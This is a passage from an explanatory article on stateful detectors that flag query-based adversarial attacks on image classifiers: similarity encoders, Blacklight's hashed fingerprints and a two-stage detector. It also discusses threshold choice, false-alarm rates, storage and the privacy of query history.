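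Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore trained a similarity encoder. They started with a small network that could classify CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs, and replaced its last layer with one that returns 256 numbers. They then trained it on two kinds of pair. A positive pair contained a photograph and an altered copy, for example one with a slight rotation, shift or change in brightness. A negative pair contained two different photographs. The loss was:

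loss = (distance within the positive pair)² + max(0, 10 − (distance within the negative pair)²)

If the positive pair is 1 apart and the negative pair is 2 apart, the loss is 1 + (10 − 4) = 7. If the negative pair is 4 apart instead, its term is zero and the loss is 1. Training therefore keeps pulling altered copies together but stops pushing different photographs apart once the distance between them reaches about 3.2.

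The encoder did little better than pixel distance on mildly altered images, but it produced six to eight times as many detections on more strongly altered ones.

### The buffer and the threshold

The detector keeps each account's recent vectors in a buffer. For every new query, it calculates the mean distance to the k nearest vectors in the buffer and flags the query if the mean is below a threshold.

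The developer chooses the threshold to give an acceptable false-alarm rate, which Chen, Carlini and Wagner set at 0.1%. With 50,000 ordinary images, the developer would calculate the mean distance for each one, sort the results and set the threshold just above the 50th smallest, so that 0.1% of the images fall below it.

Suppose k is 3, the threshold is 1.5 and the buffer holds five vectors. The distances below are made up.

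| New query | Distances to the stored vectors | Mean of the three nearest | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another version of an image sent three times | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 6.3, 7.1 | 1.0 | yes |
| A new photograph | 4.9, 5.6, 6.0, 6.6, 7.0 | 5.5 | no |
| A photograph the user has already sent once | 0, 5.8, 6.2, 6.5, 7.4 | 4.0 | no |

Averaging the distance over the k nearest neighbours lets a user send the same photograph twice without raising an alarm, but the detector can't flag anything until the buffer holds k queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner used k = 50 because larger values barely raised the threshold.

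In tests, the detector clears its buffer after each detection, as if the attacker had to open a new account. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022), which uses the method against a different attack, shows that this limits detections to one for every k + 1 queries. Ten queries can therefore trigger at most two detections when k = 3, and 51 queries can trigger at most one when k = 50.

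The original results almost reach this limit. One attack needed an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections, compared with about 6,376 when the queries are divided by 51. Another needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, compared with about 289. Both attacks eventually succeeded every time, so the defence works only if opening hundreds or thousands of accounts costs more than the attack is worth.

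The false-alarm rate is less certain because the 0.1% figure applies to unrelated photographs in random order, and real users may send ten pictures of the same damaged car or a series of frames from a camera. A developer should set the threshold using sequences from real accounts.

### Blacklight's hashed fingerprints

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, replaced the trained encoder with hashes. A hash function turns data into a short code, and a one-way hash makes it impractical to work backwards from the code. Blacklight processes each image in four steps:

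1. Round the pixel values to a few coarse levels, so that tiny changes usually disappear.
2. Write the values in one long row and slide a window of 20 values along it, one place at a time.
3. Combine the contents of each window with a secret random value and hash the result.
4. Sort the hashes, keep the top 50 as the image's fingerprint, and flag the image if enough of them match an earlier fingerprint.

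A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which give 3,053 windows. Changing one value affects at most 20 windows, or 0.7%, so the fingerprints of the original and changed images will usually be almost identical. Two unrelated photographs should share few hashes or none.

Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries, and the slowest case took fewer than 40 on average. It also flagged more than 90% of the queries in all but one type of attack, compared with less than 2% for the earlier detector. The earlier detector's figure is low mostly because of its buffer rule, which produces one flag per 51 queries, or 1.96%. Blacklight still has an advantage for a service that rejects each flagged query, since the earlier detector would let the other 50 through.

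Hashing is also much faster than comparing images directly. In a test with larger images, comparing one image with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes, whereas looking up a fingerprint takes almost the same time however many are stored.

### Intended similarity and its fast approximation

Fast methods don't measure exactly the similarity that their designers have in mind. In June 2026, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, made this difference explicit. Their intended distance between two images is the smallest distance between any part of one and any part of the other:

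D(x, y) = smallest d(x′, y′) for any part x′ of x and any part y′ of y

The parts are all the same size, and d is an ordinary distance such as Euclidean distance. Two pictures of the same object against different backgrounds can therefore count as close. Comparing every pair of parts takes too long, so the approximation compares only a random sample.

The approximate distance is never smaller than the intended one, because the closest pair in a sample can't be closer than the closest pair overall. The approximation can therefore only err by missing a similarity. Attackers can weaken any of these defences by adapting to the detector, so results against unmodified attacks are a best case.

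Lee and colleagues' detector first groups similar queries, using hashes with hidden randomness. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector runs a statistical test for patterns in the classifier's confidence from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which tends to produce such a pattern. The researchers expect none in harmless series, such as frames from a security camera.

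The next table averages the results over five attacks. Each test mixed attack queries with thousands of ordinary images and camera frames.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries found | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: attack queries found | ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-stage detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

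The paper defines these rates in two ways. In one place, it defines both as shares of the flagged queries, but the two rates don't add up to 100%, as they would under that definition. The more usual reading is that one is the share of attack queries that were flagged and the other is the share of ordinary queries that were flagged.

On that reading, most of the flags on ImageNet would still be wrong. If a stream contains 7,000 ordinary images and 50 attack queries, as the test's description suggests, a 6% false-alarm rate produces 420 false flags and 50 correct ones.

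Camera frames caused most of Blacklight's false alarms. They made up 2,000 of the 7,000 ordinary images, or 29%, so a service with fewer similar images should see far fewer false alarms. The main test also shuffled the frames, which would hide any gradual change in the classifier's confidence. In a separate test with successive frames, the two-stage detector raised no false alarms in 100 series of 50 frames. That makes a false alarm rate above about 3% of series unlikely for those cameras, but a slowly changing scene elsewhere could still look like an attack.

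The second stage also takes time. The detector needed about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet to identify an attack, while Blacklight needed two to six in most of its own tests.

### A rule for choosing the space

A developer should first list which changes the system must ignore and which it must catch. In the right embedding space, the changes to ignore move an input less than the changes to catch. Koomullil's selective gap measures this for individual prompts. The table gives some examples.

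| Purpose | Ignore | Catch | Where to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find exact copies of test questions | spacing and capitals | any other change | raw text |
| Find reworded test questions | wording and language | a different problem | embeddings, then a judge |
| Find tiny edits to one image | slight changes to pixels | a different picture | hashed fingerprints |
| Find rotated or shifted copies | position and brightness | a different picture | similarity encoder |
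| Reuse an answer | paraphrases and typing errors | reversals and new quantities | embeddings, then a check of both prompts |
| Protect an approved instruction | nothing | every change | raw text |

If no single space separates the two lists, the developer should measure both the distance between the vectors and the distance between the texts. When two prompts have similar vectors but little shared text, they may be paraphrases or merely share a topic, so the developer should run a second model on the pair. When both the vectors and the texts are similar, the developer should check the few words that differ, because one of them may be "not". When the texts are similar but the vectors are far apart, a typing error is a likely cause.

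The two distances work better as reasons to check further than as parts of one fixed formula, since the formula Frias tried didn't generalize to new examples.

### Storage and privacy

For images, vectors save a lot of space. An uncompressed colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 150 kilobytes, while a vector of 256 four-byte numbers takes up 1 kilobyte. A fingerprint made of fifty 32-byte hashes takes up 1.6 kilobytes. A million queries would need about 150 gigabytes as pictures, 1 gigabyte as vectors or 1.6 gigabytes as fingerprints.

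A text prompt of 500 ordinary English characters takes up half a kilobyte, while its embedding, a vector of 768 four-byte numbers, takes up three kilobytes. A developer who wants to compare distances between prompts with distances between vectors, or to change encoders later, must keep both, which takes about seven times as much storage as keeping the text alone.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner also chose vectors because keeping users' pictures longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Vectors reduce that risk but don't remove it, because attackers can recover some short prompts word for word from text vectors. Blacklight's hashes are harder to reverse, although someone who obtained the secret value could still test whether a particular image had been sent.

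Keeping less history also protects users. Li and colleagues suggest deleting the fingerprints and changing the secret value every day or so. A detector can't connect queries made before a deletion to those made after it, so the developer has to choose how much detection to give up for privacy. A service that looks for bursts of similar queries may need only a few hours of history. A semantic cache may keep prompts for months, so it needs stricter controls on who can read them.
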